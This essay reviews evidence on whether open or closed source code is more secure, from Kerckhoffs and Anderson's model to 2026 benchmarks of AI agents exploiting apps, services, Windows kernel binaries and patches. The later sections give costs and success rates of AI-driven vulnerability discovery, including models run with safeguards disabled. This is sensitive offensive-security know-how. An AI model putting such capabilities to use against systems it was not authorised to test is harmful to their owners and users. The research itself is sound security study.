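# Evidence from the debate over open-source and closed-source software security

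## Open source, closed source and how their security is compared

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, while the owner of closed-source, or proprietary, software keeps the source code private. Programmers, companies and governments have disagreed for decades about which protects users better against attackers. Both sides start from the fact that anyone who can read a program's code can look for mistakes in it, then repair or exploit them.

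Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into machine instructions that run on a user's computer, and buyers of closed-source software normally receive only this compiled program. Compiling preserves the program's behaviour but discards most of what helps a human reader, such as the names a programmer chose and the comments explaining a difficult step. This makes flaws harder to find without the source, but Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) pointed out in *Increased security through open source* that attackers can still find them using debuggers, which let them watch a program run, and disassemblers, which turn machine instructions back into a rough listing.

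Whether software is open source does not depend on its price. Adobe's Acrobat Reader costs nothing and is closed, while the database MySQL is open and has a paid version (Schryen, 2011, *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*). Open projects also differ in who writes the code. Some accept contributions from any volunteer, and others leave the work to a small, controlled group. The best-known formal definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, also requires permission to modify and redistribute the code, but most of the security arguments need only the right to read it.

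All large programs contain bugs. Schryen cites an assumption by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson that there is about one for every 35 lines of code. A bug that an attacker can use to break a system's security is a vulnerability. In a typical vulnerability, a program copies incoming data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. An attacker who sends too much data can overwrite the neighbouring memory, sometimes with their own instructions. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, and users usually receive it in a new version.

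Two public records hold most of the data that researchers use. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each published vulnerability an identifying number. The American non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999, and it has grown from 321 entries to more than 300,000, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which belongs to the US standards agency NIST, lists every CVE entry and adds details to many, chiefly the affected products and a severity score from 0 to 10 (worst) on the standard CVSS scale.

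### The life of a vulnerability

Programmers introduce vulnerabilities into code, usually by accident and occasionally on purpose. A vulnerability may go unnoticed for years before an employee of the software's maker, an outside researcher or an attacker finds it, either by chance or by looking for it. An attacker can keep the vulnerability secret and exploit it, while a well-meaning finder normally reports it privately to the maker.

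The open-source project curl, whose software many other programs use to transfer data over the internet, documents how it handles security reports unusually well. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), described a team of seven maintainers who were receiving three or four reports a week and had handled almost 600 in a little over six years. They dismissed most of them quickly. Some described ordinary bugs that didn't affect security. For the small fraction that proved to be real vulnerabilities, the team and the reporter worked out what triggered the flaw and what damage it could do, agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and wrote a first patch.

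Secrecy about a flaw matters most between the report and the fix, because disclosure then helps attackers while users have no fix to install. On 7 October 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one report had been serious enough to bring the next release forward by a few weeks. He gave the flaw's number, CVE-2026-92392, and its severity, high, a grade the project had used only twice since 2021. Everything else stayed private until 14 October, when the project released a corrected version that also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Anyone could read curl's source code during that week, but the team did not reveal where in the code the flaw was.

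A vulnerability's publication and its patch do not always come at the same time. Schryen explains why a maker may prefer not to patch: its customers bear most of the losses from an attack, the announcement hurts its reputation, and the patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions. Such comparison has probably become easier. In *Google*, an article on the company's threat research, Greig (2026) reported that attackers may now be using AI tools to analyse patches and announcements. Google's researchers saw a first group of attackers exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. A patch can also introduce a new vulnerability, which starts the cycle again.

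Users still have to install the fix. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson noted that it can be rational for customers to delay, since an update may stop a critical system from working. He added that most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had patches. By contrast, the Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day attack as malicious use of a flaw before a patch is publicly available.

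Researchers measure two periods in a flaw's history. Vulnerability lifetime runs from the flaw's entry into the code until the fix, and time to patch runs from the report to the release of the fix. A flaw can have a long lifetime but a short time to patch. For example, curl's maintainers might take a week to fix a reported flaw that had been in the code for a decade.

### The two arguments

Supporters of openness argue that published code attracts more reviewers, who find and fix more flaws. The programmer Eric Raymond summarized this argument as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Hoepman and Jacobs add that customers can hire their own reviewers instead of trusting the maker's word, and can repair the program themselves if the maker is slow or has gone out of business. They also argue that programmers who expect strangers to read their work have a reason to write it more carefully.

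Opponents answer that publishing code also helps attackers search it for vulnerabilities, and that defenders have to remove every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one. Publication does not oblige any qualified person to read the code, and many open projects are neglected after an early period of activity. Opponents therefore expect attackers to read the code even if no qualified defender does. A company that keeps its code closed can still pay specialists to examine it.

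Both effects are real, so the dispute is about their size, and Anderson proved that they cancel out under idealised assumptions. Hoepman and Jacobs remove some of the confusion by using "security" for the number and severity of a system's vulnerabilities, "exposure" for the likelihood of a successful attack, and "risk" for that likelihood combined with the damage. When a company publishes a program's code, the program's security in this sense does not immediately change, because it still has the same bugs, but its exposure probably rises. Hoepman and Jacobs concede this and expect repairs to outweigh it in the long run, a prediction that still has to be tested.

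Both sides also have to account for a much older rule, which the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in January 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second of his six requirements for a military cipher was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was referring to the tables, code books or machines needed to operate the cipher, not to the key, the short changeable piece of information that unlocks a particular set of messages. He reasoned that an army has to distribute this equipment widely and risks losing it in every engagement. Correspondents can change a key at will, whereas replacing the whole system is slow and expensive. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, generalizes that every secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

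Cryptographers almost universally accept Kerckhoffs's principle that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. But Kerckhoffs did not require designers to publish the system, so his principle settles less of the debate over open and closed source than people sometimes suppose. A company can plan for the theft of its source code and still prefer to keep it secret.

Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule against relying on secrecy concerned the design of a system. Hoepman and Jacobs observe that a system's design and its construction were then nearly the same thing, while a modern program may have a sound design but code full of mistakes. They believe the rule should cover source code as well, but acknowledge that academics disagree. The counterargument they report is that reviewers can usually find the logical errors in a published design, so publishing it may expose only a few errors that can be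 fixed, but nobody expects to find every bug in a large body of code, so publishing the code keeps exposing more.

### Four kinds of disclosure

People who argue about "openness" in security often mean different kinds of disclosure. An organisation can publish its source code, as curl does. It can publish a system's design (how the parts fit together and what protects them) without releasing any code. The security of third-generation mobile phone networks, for instance, is based on openly published standards. An organisation can also publish known but unfixed flaws, or describe its own security practices, such as who can access which systems, how it checks its staff and which attackers it prepares for.

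These choices are largely independent. For years the curl project published all its code while keeping serious flaws secret. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked for reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in its public tracker, but serious flaws still go through the private channel. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that the number of reports had worn the maintainers out, and that more people could help to assess and fix the flaws in public. In the opposite case, an outsider publishes a flaw against the owner's wishes. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting on weaknesses in cash machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. The researchers published their attacks just before the hearing, and readers downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

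Evidence about one kind of disclosure may not apply to another, because attackers and helpful outsiders get different things from each. Someone with the source code can compile it, run it on a private machine and test an idea thousands of times without anyone noticing. A company's access rules can't be run, so a reader can only check whether the company follows them by asking or by breaking in. Publishing an unfixed flaw saves attackers from having to search for it. This does most harm if they would never have found the flaw alone, and researchers have disagreed about how likely that is. Schryen contrasts Eric Rescorla, who thought independent rediscovery extremely rare and argued against disclosure, with Andy Ozment, whose study of the operating system OpenBSD suggested otherwise.

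Software is also repaired differently, since its maker can send one patch to every user. An organisation that learns of a weakness in its staff checks or its building has to change how people work, and outsiders cannot make that change for it.

### Measuring security indirectly

Counting the vulnerabilities in comparable open and closed programs cannot settle the dispute, because the count would have to include flaws that nobody has found. In October 2026 the curl project enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service with which the AI company Anthropic searches important open-source software for flaws. Stenberg (2026) recounted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email listing 45 more claimed vulnerabilities arrived on 5 November, three weeks after the release that fixed 22. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. The claims still needed human review, and the maintainers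 may well reject many. Still, a new search had quickly produced many more suspected flaws in a program whose developers already took security seriously.

Every study therefore measures a substitute, most commonly the number of published vulnerabilities, which varies with how hard people search for them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November and that another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. The research group Epoch AI (2026) looked only at serious flaws from 21 well-known organisations and found about 2,500 in July, some five times the monthly record before April. It cautioned that greater interest in bug hunting may explain part of the jump, and that the figures omit flaws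 that have been found but not published.

The number of recorded flaws also depends on who issues identifiers and what rules they follow. The website Zero Day Clock, which tracks attacks on known flaws, attributes part of the rise to the CVE programme's decision to let more organisations issue identifiers. The curl project issues identifiers for its own flaws, and Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, acknowledges that its maintainers decide whether an issue gets one. A project with identical code but stricter criteria would report a different total.

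Severity scores, which are meant to correct for trivial entries, have become less complete. NIST used to try to analyse every CVE. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 NIST has prioritised entries that meet certain criteria and left the rest without immediate analysis (NIST, 2026). It has also stopped routinely adding its own score where the submitter supplied one. Researchers whose data span this date could mistake a change in NIST's workload for a change in the software.

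Vulnerability lifetimes avoid some of these problems, because a project does not score better just by finding few flaws. To calculate a lifetime, a researcher has to know when the flaw entered the code. Open projects usually publish a dated history of every change, but closed projects rarely show theirs to outsiders, so the method works best for open-source software. The data also omit flaws that nobody has found yet, which may include the oldest.

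Time to patch measures the software maker's diligence more than the quality of the code. Calculating it also requires dates that may exist only in private correspondence. Schryen warned against taking these dates from the NVD, because an entry can appear there an unknown time after the actual disclosure.

Counting attacks comes closest to measuring what users care about, but attacks also depend on how many people use a product and how much an attacker stands to gain. A flawed program that few people run may therefore look safe. The number of exploited vulnerabilities is also uncertain. For the first eight months of 2026, Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in that period, while Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues and dates each flaw by its first listing, showed 674. VulnCheck's catalogue had 1,363 entries for the year by mid-November.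 Each list has its own inclusion rules. The Next Web reported that evidence of an attack often surfaces long after the flaw's disclosure, so all the lists lag behind events.

These substitutes fail in different ways, so a result is more credible when several of them agree than when one shows a large gap.

AI labs now face a similar question about whether to disclose how they protect their models. A lab that does so reveals its security design and practices but keeps the models and most of its code private. Most of the evidence from the software debate concerns source code, so it is unclear how much of it applies to this kind of disclosure, and whether publishing would help the lab's defenders more than it would help a thief.

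## Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally

The main theoretical result in this debate favours neither open nor closed systems. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson (2002) compared two systems that differ only in how hard their vulnerabilities are to find. He proved that, under standard assumptions, making the search easier or harder affects attackers and defenders equally. Some readers took this to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. Anderson replied in a 2005 book chapter that most real systems break the assumptions in important ways, and that the theorem helps people see which differences matter.

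### Why the difficulty of the search cancels out

The proof uses a reliability growth model, which describes how a system's failure rate falls as testers find and remove its flaws. Engineers developed these models for bugs in general, but they can also be used for any type of bug common enough to analyze statistically, including vulnerabilities. In that case, a "failure" is the discovery of a vulnerability.

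Testers tend to find the easiest flaws first. If they come across a particular flaw r times an hour on average, the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−rt). After 1,000 hours, a flaw that takes 100 hours on average to find is almost certainly gone, while one that takes 100,000 hours has a 99% chance of remaining. The system's failure rate is the sum of the rates of the remaining flaws. Anderson, Robert Brady and Robin Ball had shown that this sum is about K/t over a wide range of testing times, where K is a constant that is lower when the original code is better.

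The failure rate falls slowly, since doubling the hours of testing only halves it. This is because some slightly harder flaws always remain, however long the testers work. The formula corresponds to roughly equal numbers of flaws in each tenfold range of difficulty, so about as many take 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as take 10,000 to 100,000.

The search difficulty factor, λ, is how many times harder it is to find a flaw without the source code than with it. If the maker closes the source and only the attackers lose access to the code, they find flaws at a rate of K/(λt), and the system is λ times safer. But if the testers also had to work without the code, their t hours removed only as many flaws as t/λ hours with the code would have. Replacing t with t/λ gives K/(λ × t/λ), which equals K/t, the same rate as with open source.

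For example, take a program with K = 1, 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 5, the top of the range that Anderson cites for mature systems. If the program is open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw. If it is closed, 10,000 hours of testing find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with the code would. An attacker who had the code could therefore find the next flaw in about 2,000 hours, but an attacker without it needs five times as long, or about 10,000 hours. The closed program contains more flaws than the open one, but attackers find them at the same rate.

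Closing the source may hinder attackers more than defenders, because a company's own programmers can still read the code. Anderson answers that these programmers do only a small part of the testing. A large commercial product may have dozens of testers inside the company and tens of thousands outside it, who try early versions without the source. Even if working without the source makes testers 100 times less effective (λ = 100), 20,000 outsiders would contribute as much per hour as 200 insiders. This answer is weaker for vulnerabilities than for ordinary bugs, because customers notice when a program crashes but few of them try to break into it. If a company's own specialists search the code thoroughly and attackers have to work without it, the company should keep at least part of the λ-fold advantage.

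### What the theorem predicts for exposed code

The same calculation applies to closed code that later becomes public. The table uses the same program, with 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 5.

| Testing | Attack | Time for an attacker to find the next flaw |
|---|---|---|
| With the source | With the source | 10,000 hours |
| Without the source | Without the source | 10,000 hours |
| With the source | Without the source | 50,000 hours |
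| Without the source | With the source | 2,000 hours |

Anderson considered a maker that gives its source code to outside testers. He expected the product to look less reliable at first, because the testers would find more bugs, and then to return to its earlier reliability once the maker's staff had fixed many more of them. He did not apply this reasoning to attackers, but the model implies that code tested only while closed should be about λ times easier to attack for a time after it becomes public. In the example, the attacker's search time drops from 10,000 hours to 2,000.

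Defenders can make up the difference with another 8,000 hours of testing, this time with the source. That would take four full-time people about a year, or 200 people about a week. The length of the dangerous period depends on how many defenders start reading the code, and how soon. Exposure also cuts the attacker's time by a factor of λ if insiders tested the program with the source, from 50,000 hours to 10,000. In that case, however, the exposed program is no easier to attack than an open one with the same amount of testing. Leaks of proprietary code could be used to test the prediction.

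### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that someone repairs each flaw as soon as it is found. Anderson compares it to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue. Yet when European governments auctioned mobile phone frequencies, small differences in the rules had huge effects. Britain and Denmark raised large sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little.

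Immediate repair is probably the least realistic assumption. A study of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Software makers have to test a fix and send it to millions of customers, who may delay installing it. Delay matters most when a researcher publishes a new type of attack. Anyone can browse the Linux source code to see whether the attack might work there, while checking Windows requires building test cases. People defending Linux can check as quickly as attackers, but their fix still has to reach users.

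Flaws are also often related. In the early 2000s, most reported vulnerabilities in operating systems involved programs that wrote more data into a block of memory than it could hold. At first this may have helped attackers, who could write one tool to bombard many programs with unsuitable input. Later it helped defenders, who developed compilers and other tools that block these attacks. Related flaws can also make a system fail suddenly. This happened to the security processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs, after researchers published the first attacks on them.

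People who attack a product after its release are also often much better at finding flaws than evaluators paid by its maker. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Anderson used Windows and Linux to show that users also differ as testers. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and, by the formula, should have been that much more reliable. He inferred that Linux had better original code, more effective testing or both. The comparison is rough because the number of users is a poor measure of how many people look for vulnerabilities.

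Companies may have reasons not to fix a flaw they know about. Anderson had seen companies keep quiet about flaws until television coverage forced them to act, partly because a patch would contradict their earlier claims of perfect protection. His team once gave a company nine months to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the company's departments spent the whole time arguing over who was to blame. He also reported that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while.

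Open projects have a different weakness because each user can leave the work to others. The economist Hal Varian found that when security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, people contribute less than would be best for the group, although reliability still improves as more of them take part. Volunteers also prefer to fix problems that irritate them, so they are unlikely to study the Linux software that controls smartcard readers as closely as an enemy government might. Anderson compared the attackers to bandits who can gather at any bank on the frontier while the sheriff has to defend every one. He was not fully persuaded by this argument, because if flaws are scattered at random, an attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one part of the code.

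Some of these departures favor attackers and others favor defenders, and Anderson did not estimate their sizes. He called for data, ideally on a program that had split into an open version and a closed one.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Anderson was more worried about systems with a very large number of flaws that are each very hard to find. In his extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker can use any of them, so finding one takes only about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand of the million flaws, so the chance that these include the one the attacker found is about 0.1%.

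This example also shows when λ does not cancel, although Anderson did not say so. With λ = 5, closing the source raises the attacker's search time from 1,000 hours to 5,000. It also reduces the number of flaws the defender finds from 1,000 to 200, but that hardly matters because about a million remain either way. Openness and secrecy are equivalent only if testing removes a substantial share of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Otherwise, secrecy protects the system better.

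Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that this share was substantial. He imagined a researcher who has discovered a vulnerability. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they break into the many computers whose owners are slow to install the fix. If the researcher says nothing, perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again, but an attacker might find it independently and exploit it in secret before it becomes public.

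Rescorla used C_pub for the damage from attacks after publication, C_priv for the extra damage from secret attacks, and p for the probability of rediscovery. He assumed that any second finder would be an attacker, which favours disclosure. Under that assumption, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub. If secret attacks would add a tenth to the damage, p has to be above 91%.

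To estimate p, he used a US government database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should have found fewer as it aged. He saw no clear decline in two closed systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, or in two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which they entered the code and found a clear decline only among those from 1999. When he pooled all the data, which exaggerated any decline, he estimated that half the flaws disappeared in about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with no decline, in which case p would be close to zero and reporting flaws would only cause more attacks.

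Rescorla recommended putting less effort into hunting for flaws and more into automatic patching and recovery from attacks. He exempted research into new types of vulnerability. He also noted that a closed-source maker might avoid the problem by including a fix in a routine update without announcing it, which an open project generally cannot do. If such fixes stay secret, they give closed source an advantage that Anderson's model leaves out. Even in 2004, however, persistent rumours held that attackers analysed patches to find the flaws the patches fixed.

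Rescorla's argument depends heavily on the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, objected that discoveries come in clusters, because researchers who learn of a new kind of mistake search many programs for it. In a mailing-list thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, another critic pointed out that an attacker could use a secret flaw to release a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. Secret attacks might then do far more damage than Rescorla assumed. Rescorla conceded in the same discussion that it was an open question how often flaws are rediscovered.

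In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment then found direct evidence of rediscovery. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with reporting the same vulnerability. Ozment checked these people's published reports, or wrote to them, to learn whether they had worked independently. Of the 182 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited anyone, at least 14, or 7.69%, had two or three independent finders. In one case the reports arrived nine days apart. The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every finder, and Ozment could count only rediscoveries made before Microsoft released a patch, which usually took less than three months. He suggested that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools, search the same small security-critical parts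 of a program and follow the same fashions.

These figures refute the assumption that rediscovery is negligible, but they do not settle whether disclosure is worthwhile. If 7.69% of flaws gained a second finder every three months, about 27% would have one within a year, and the share would pass 91% only after seven or eight years. Even that is probably too fast, since the most obvious flaws are rediscovered first. The finders in Ozment's data also reported their flaws to Microsoft, and attackers may look for different ones. The research organisation RAND, quoted by the security company Flashpoint, gave this explanation for the small overlap it had observed between privately held and publicly reported flaws. The argument therefore depends partly on how much damage secret attacks do, which neither Rescorla nor Ozment measured.

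In *Software Security Growth Modeling* (2005), Ozment also tested whether flaws run out, using the open-source operating system OpenBSD. He used the project's records to find when each vulnerability entered the code and when someone fixed it. From the best-fitting model, he estimated that people had found 58.4% of the vulnerabilities in version 2.2 after 54 months. The models fitted only when he counted related flaws found together as a single discovery, which confirms that individual flaws are not independent. In a separate test, he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Neither Ozment nor Rescorla knew how many people were searching, and if that number was growing, the rate could have stayed constant even as the supply of flaws shrank. Using more data, Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found that the rate of discovery did decline in OpenBSD's older code, though more slowly than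 Ozment had first estimated.

### The case for opening the source

Hoepman and Jacobs argue that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers, who can find flaws without the source. Customers of a closed program cannot repair it even after its maker stops supporting it, as Microsoft did with Windows NT Server 4.0. If one user of an open program writes a patch, everyone else can install it. Users can also rebuild the program with extra checks that detect memory errors as it runs, or remove parts they don't need. In Anderson's terms, openness shortens the delay before repair, and if it makes programmers more careful, it also lowers K.

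They add that customers tend to overestimate how much secrecy protects them. Attackers gradually learn about the flaws in a closed program and keep some of them secret. The likelihood of a successful attack therefore rises towards the level that publication would have caused at the start, while customers still believe it is low. With open code, anyone can at least assess the danger.

Hoepman and Jacobs offer little measurement to support their conclusion, which they describe as a conviction. They exclude software built into devices that owners cannot easily update, where publishing the code would help attackers find flaws that nobody could quickly repair. They also assume competent management. In November 2003, developers of the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system discovered a backdoor (a deliberately hidden way in) disguised as an error check. Hoepman and Jacobs blame such cases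 on the practice of accepting code from strangers, which a project can avoid while still publishing its code.

### When disclosure helps defenders

The legal scholar Peter Swire asked why computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". He answered in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that the effect of disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Anderson's theorem links these two quantities, but Swire lets them vary separately, which gives four cases.

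| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: everyone already has the information | Open source: outsiders improve the defence, and attackers learn little |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the enemy learns about the defence, and outsiders cannot improve it | Information sharing: a warning is useful to both sides |

The case for open source thus assumes that attackers learn little from disclosure, that outsiders improve the design, and that the improvements spread to other users. Swire thought secrecy was more useful than supporters of open source admitted, because at least one of these assumptions is often false. An army knows who its defenders are and can order them to adopt a better defence, so it gains little by telling the public. Disclosure is more useful when a product has many unknown users, because its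 maker cannot force them to install a fix and cannot warn them without also warning attackers.

Secrecy also works best against a first attack. Soldiers who attack a base may not survive to use what they learn about a hidden trap, but someone who attacks a mass-market program can fail thousands of times with little consequence and learn from each attempt. Swire therefore expected secrecy to be weak protection for widely sold software, firewalls and encryption methods.

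The security researcher Dave Aitel went further and argued that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. In the exchange reproduced in Aitel (2004), *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Swire replied that this is not true of software that runs on someone else's system. The attacker may have only occasional access to it, and each failed attempt gives the owner a chance to notice the attack.

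## How far hiding the source code slows the search for flaws

Anderson's theorem holds for any value of the search difficulty factor, λ, but the value matters when a company's own staff can read the code and outsiders cannot. Secrecy gives the company a large advantage if λ is 100, but if λ is close to 1, the company gains almost nothing from secrecy and loses outside help.

### Ways to examine a program without its source

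The simplest way to search for flaws is to try inputs and see what happens. Tools called fuzzers automate this by feeding a program millions of random files or messages and recording which ones make it crash. A fuzzer needs no knowledge of the code, but it tends to miss flaws that do not cause a crash, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

People can also read the compiled program with a disassembler, which produces a rough listing of its instructions, or a decompiler, which reconstructs an approximation of the source code.

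Comparing a program before and after a patch is a quick way to find the flaw that the patch fixed. Anderson thought one real advantage of having the source was that it made newly added code, where most bugs are, easier to identify. Comparing two compiled releases gives some of the same information.

Reading compiled code and comparing versions of it both require a copy of the program. Anyone who buys Windows or installs a phone app has one, but users of a hosted service, which runs on its owner's computers, do not. They can send it requests and read the JavaScript that it sends to their browsers, but they cannot see the code on the server. The owner can also limit the number of requests, watch for suspicious ones, and repair the server without giving anybody two versions to compare. So λ should be larger for hosted services than for programs that users install.

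### Tests with and without the source

Anderson took his range of 3 to 5 from Norman Fenton and Martin Neil's 1999 critique of models for predicting software defects. His own 2002 paper used a factor of seven only as an example. The range was for bugs in general, so it may not hold for vulnerabilities, and it is older than free decompilers such as Ghidra.

AI agents have made λ easier to measure. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and work through a long task on its own. Researchers can give the source code to one copy of an agent, withhold it from another and compare the results. People are harder to test this way because someone who has studied a program's source cannot forget it before trying again without it.

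The closest test so far is *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which five agents attacked 13 Android apps. In half of the tasks the agents had only the compiled app, which the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and in the other half they also had the source code. Agents had two attempts of two hours each at every task, and succeeded if either attempt broke one of the app's security rules. For example, no other app on the phone should be able to change the location that a home-automation app reports, because the front door may unlock when the phone arrives home.

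| | Compiled app only | Compiled app and source |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks from another app on the phone | 26 of 65 | 27 of 65 |
| Successful attacks on the app's server | 10 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| All successful attacks | 36 of 125 (28.8%) | 41 of 125 (32.8%) |
| Different flaws identified | 12 | 17 |

Access to the source code raised the agents' success rate by about a seventh and the number of different flaws they found by about 40%. They found seven flaws only with the source and two only without it. Most of the extra successes were in attacks on servers, where outsiders have the least to examine, but a difference of four successes could easily be due to chance.

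These ratios probably understate λ, which compares search times. If an agent finds a flaw in ten minutes with the source and in 50 minutes without it, λ is 5, but a two-hour test records a success in both cases. The apps were also open source, so the models may have seen the code in training even when the researchers withheld it. Other features of the test could have inflated the ratios. For instance, only the agents with the source had unrestricted internet access.

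The same test weakly suggests that better models depend less on the source code. The most successful agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, had 9 successes out of 25 without the source and 10 with it, while the least successful, which used the open model GLM-5.2, had 4 without it and 6 with it. Two agents that used Anthropic's Claude models each did as well without the source as with it, but they refused to continue in many runs, which makes their results hard to interpret.

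In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) found a larger effect in a test that resembled an attack on a hosted service. They built 20 small services, each with one deliberate flaw, and ran agents against them 600 times. The agents could send requests to the running service in every run and could also read its source in half of them. The agents found and demonstrated the flaw in 67.0% of runs with the source and 32.7% without it. An attacker without the source would need about twice as many runs on average. That is a small obstacle when all 600 runs cost $40.88 in model fees, or about 14 cents per demonstrated flaw.

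The agents could make up some of the difference by trying more often. Using three independent agents on the same service instead of one raised the success rate by 20 percentage points without the source, but by only 6.7 points with it. However, these services ran on the researchers' own computer, where nobody was watching for an attack, so λ for a real service is probably higher than this test suggests. The models were also older than those in Zhang's test, but the tasks differed too, so comparing the two results cannot show whether λ has fallen as models have improved.

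### What a search of closed software costs

Other researchers have measured how many flaws AI agents can find in closed-source programs, but did not compare them with agents that had the source code. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven AI models search 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. The agents had the compiled components, a decompiler and a debugger, but no hint of where the flaws were. The agents found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had examined, for $53,500 in model fees.

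Costs varied widely between models. In the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at an average of $37 each, and Claude Opus 5 found 56 at $175 each. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only 19, but at $11 each. Many of the flaws were minor. The researchers judged that 24 of GPT-6 Sol's could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges, so each of these more serious flaws cost about $180 to find. The figures exclude the cost of the computers on which the agents ran their tests.

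Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol with less information. Microsoft lets people download symbols for Windows, which are the names of functions and other parts of the compiled code, but a software maker can withhold them. Without symbols, the agent found 37% fewer flaws. With symbols but no decompiler, a tool that software makers cannot stop attackers from using, it found 67% fewer. The researchers ran each of these conditions only once, and the loss without symbols occurred entirely in the components that handle file systems.

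If a flaw costs $37 to find without the source and λ is 5, it would cost about $7 to find with the source. Neither price would deter a serious attacker. Microsoft can pay for the same search and also has the source, but secrecy offers little protection until Microsoft has run that search and fixed the flaws it finds.

Some of the remaining difficulty comes from a lack of suitable tools, which others can build. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an agent designed for compiled Windows programs. In a test on 20 components, it produced a working demonstration of the flaw in 67.5% of cases, while ordinary coding agents produced none. It also found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, for which Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards.

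AI also makes it harder to hide a fix. Rescorla had suggested that a closed-source maker could repair a flaw in a routine update without announcing it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find such a repair. In each of 100 tasks, an agent received compiled versions of a program from before and after a patch for a real vulnerability, with no source code or description of the flaw. The best agent identified the flaw in 88% of the tasks and exploited it in 20%. The tests used models with their safeguards turned off by special permission, so ordinary customers might do worse. Even so, makers of installed software can no longer count on an unannounced fix staying secret, though owners of hosted services still can, because outsiders never receive either version.

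Anthropic reported similar abilities in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company had the model reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, search the reconstruction for flaws, and check them against the original. Anthropic found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, including some that could crash servers remotely or give an attacker full control of a smartphone.

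None of these flaws had a public fix at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of two withheld documents so that readers can later confirm the documents existed at the time. It did not report how many closed programs it had searched, how often the model succeeded or what the work cost. It did give some costs for open code, such as less than $20,000 for a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The report therefore shows that Mythos Preview can find serious flaws without the source, but not how much the missing source slowed it down.

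Carlini and colleagues also warned that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker, because AI models can get through tedious work quickly. They were writing about protections inside programs, but the same reasoning applies to hidden source code when the attacker has the compiled program. Reconstructing the code used to take an expert a long time, and a company can now use many copies of a model to do this kind of work at once.

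### Cal.com's decision to close its code

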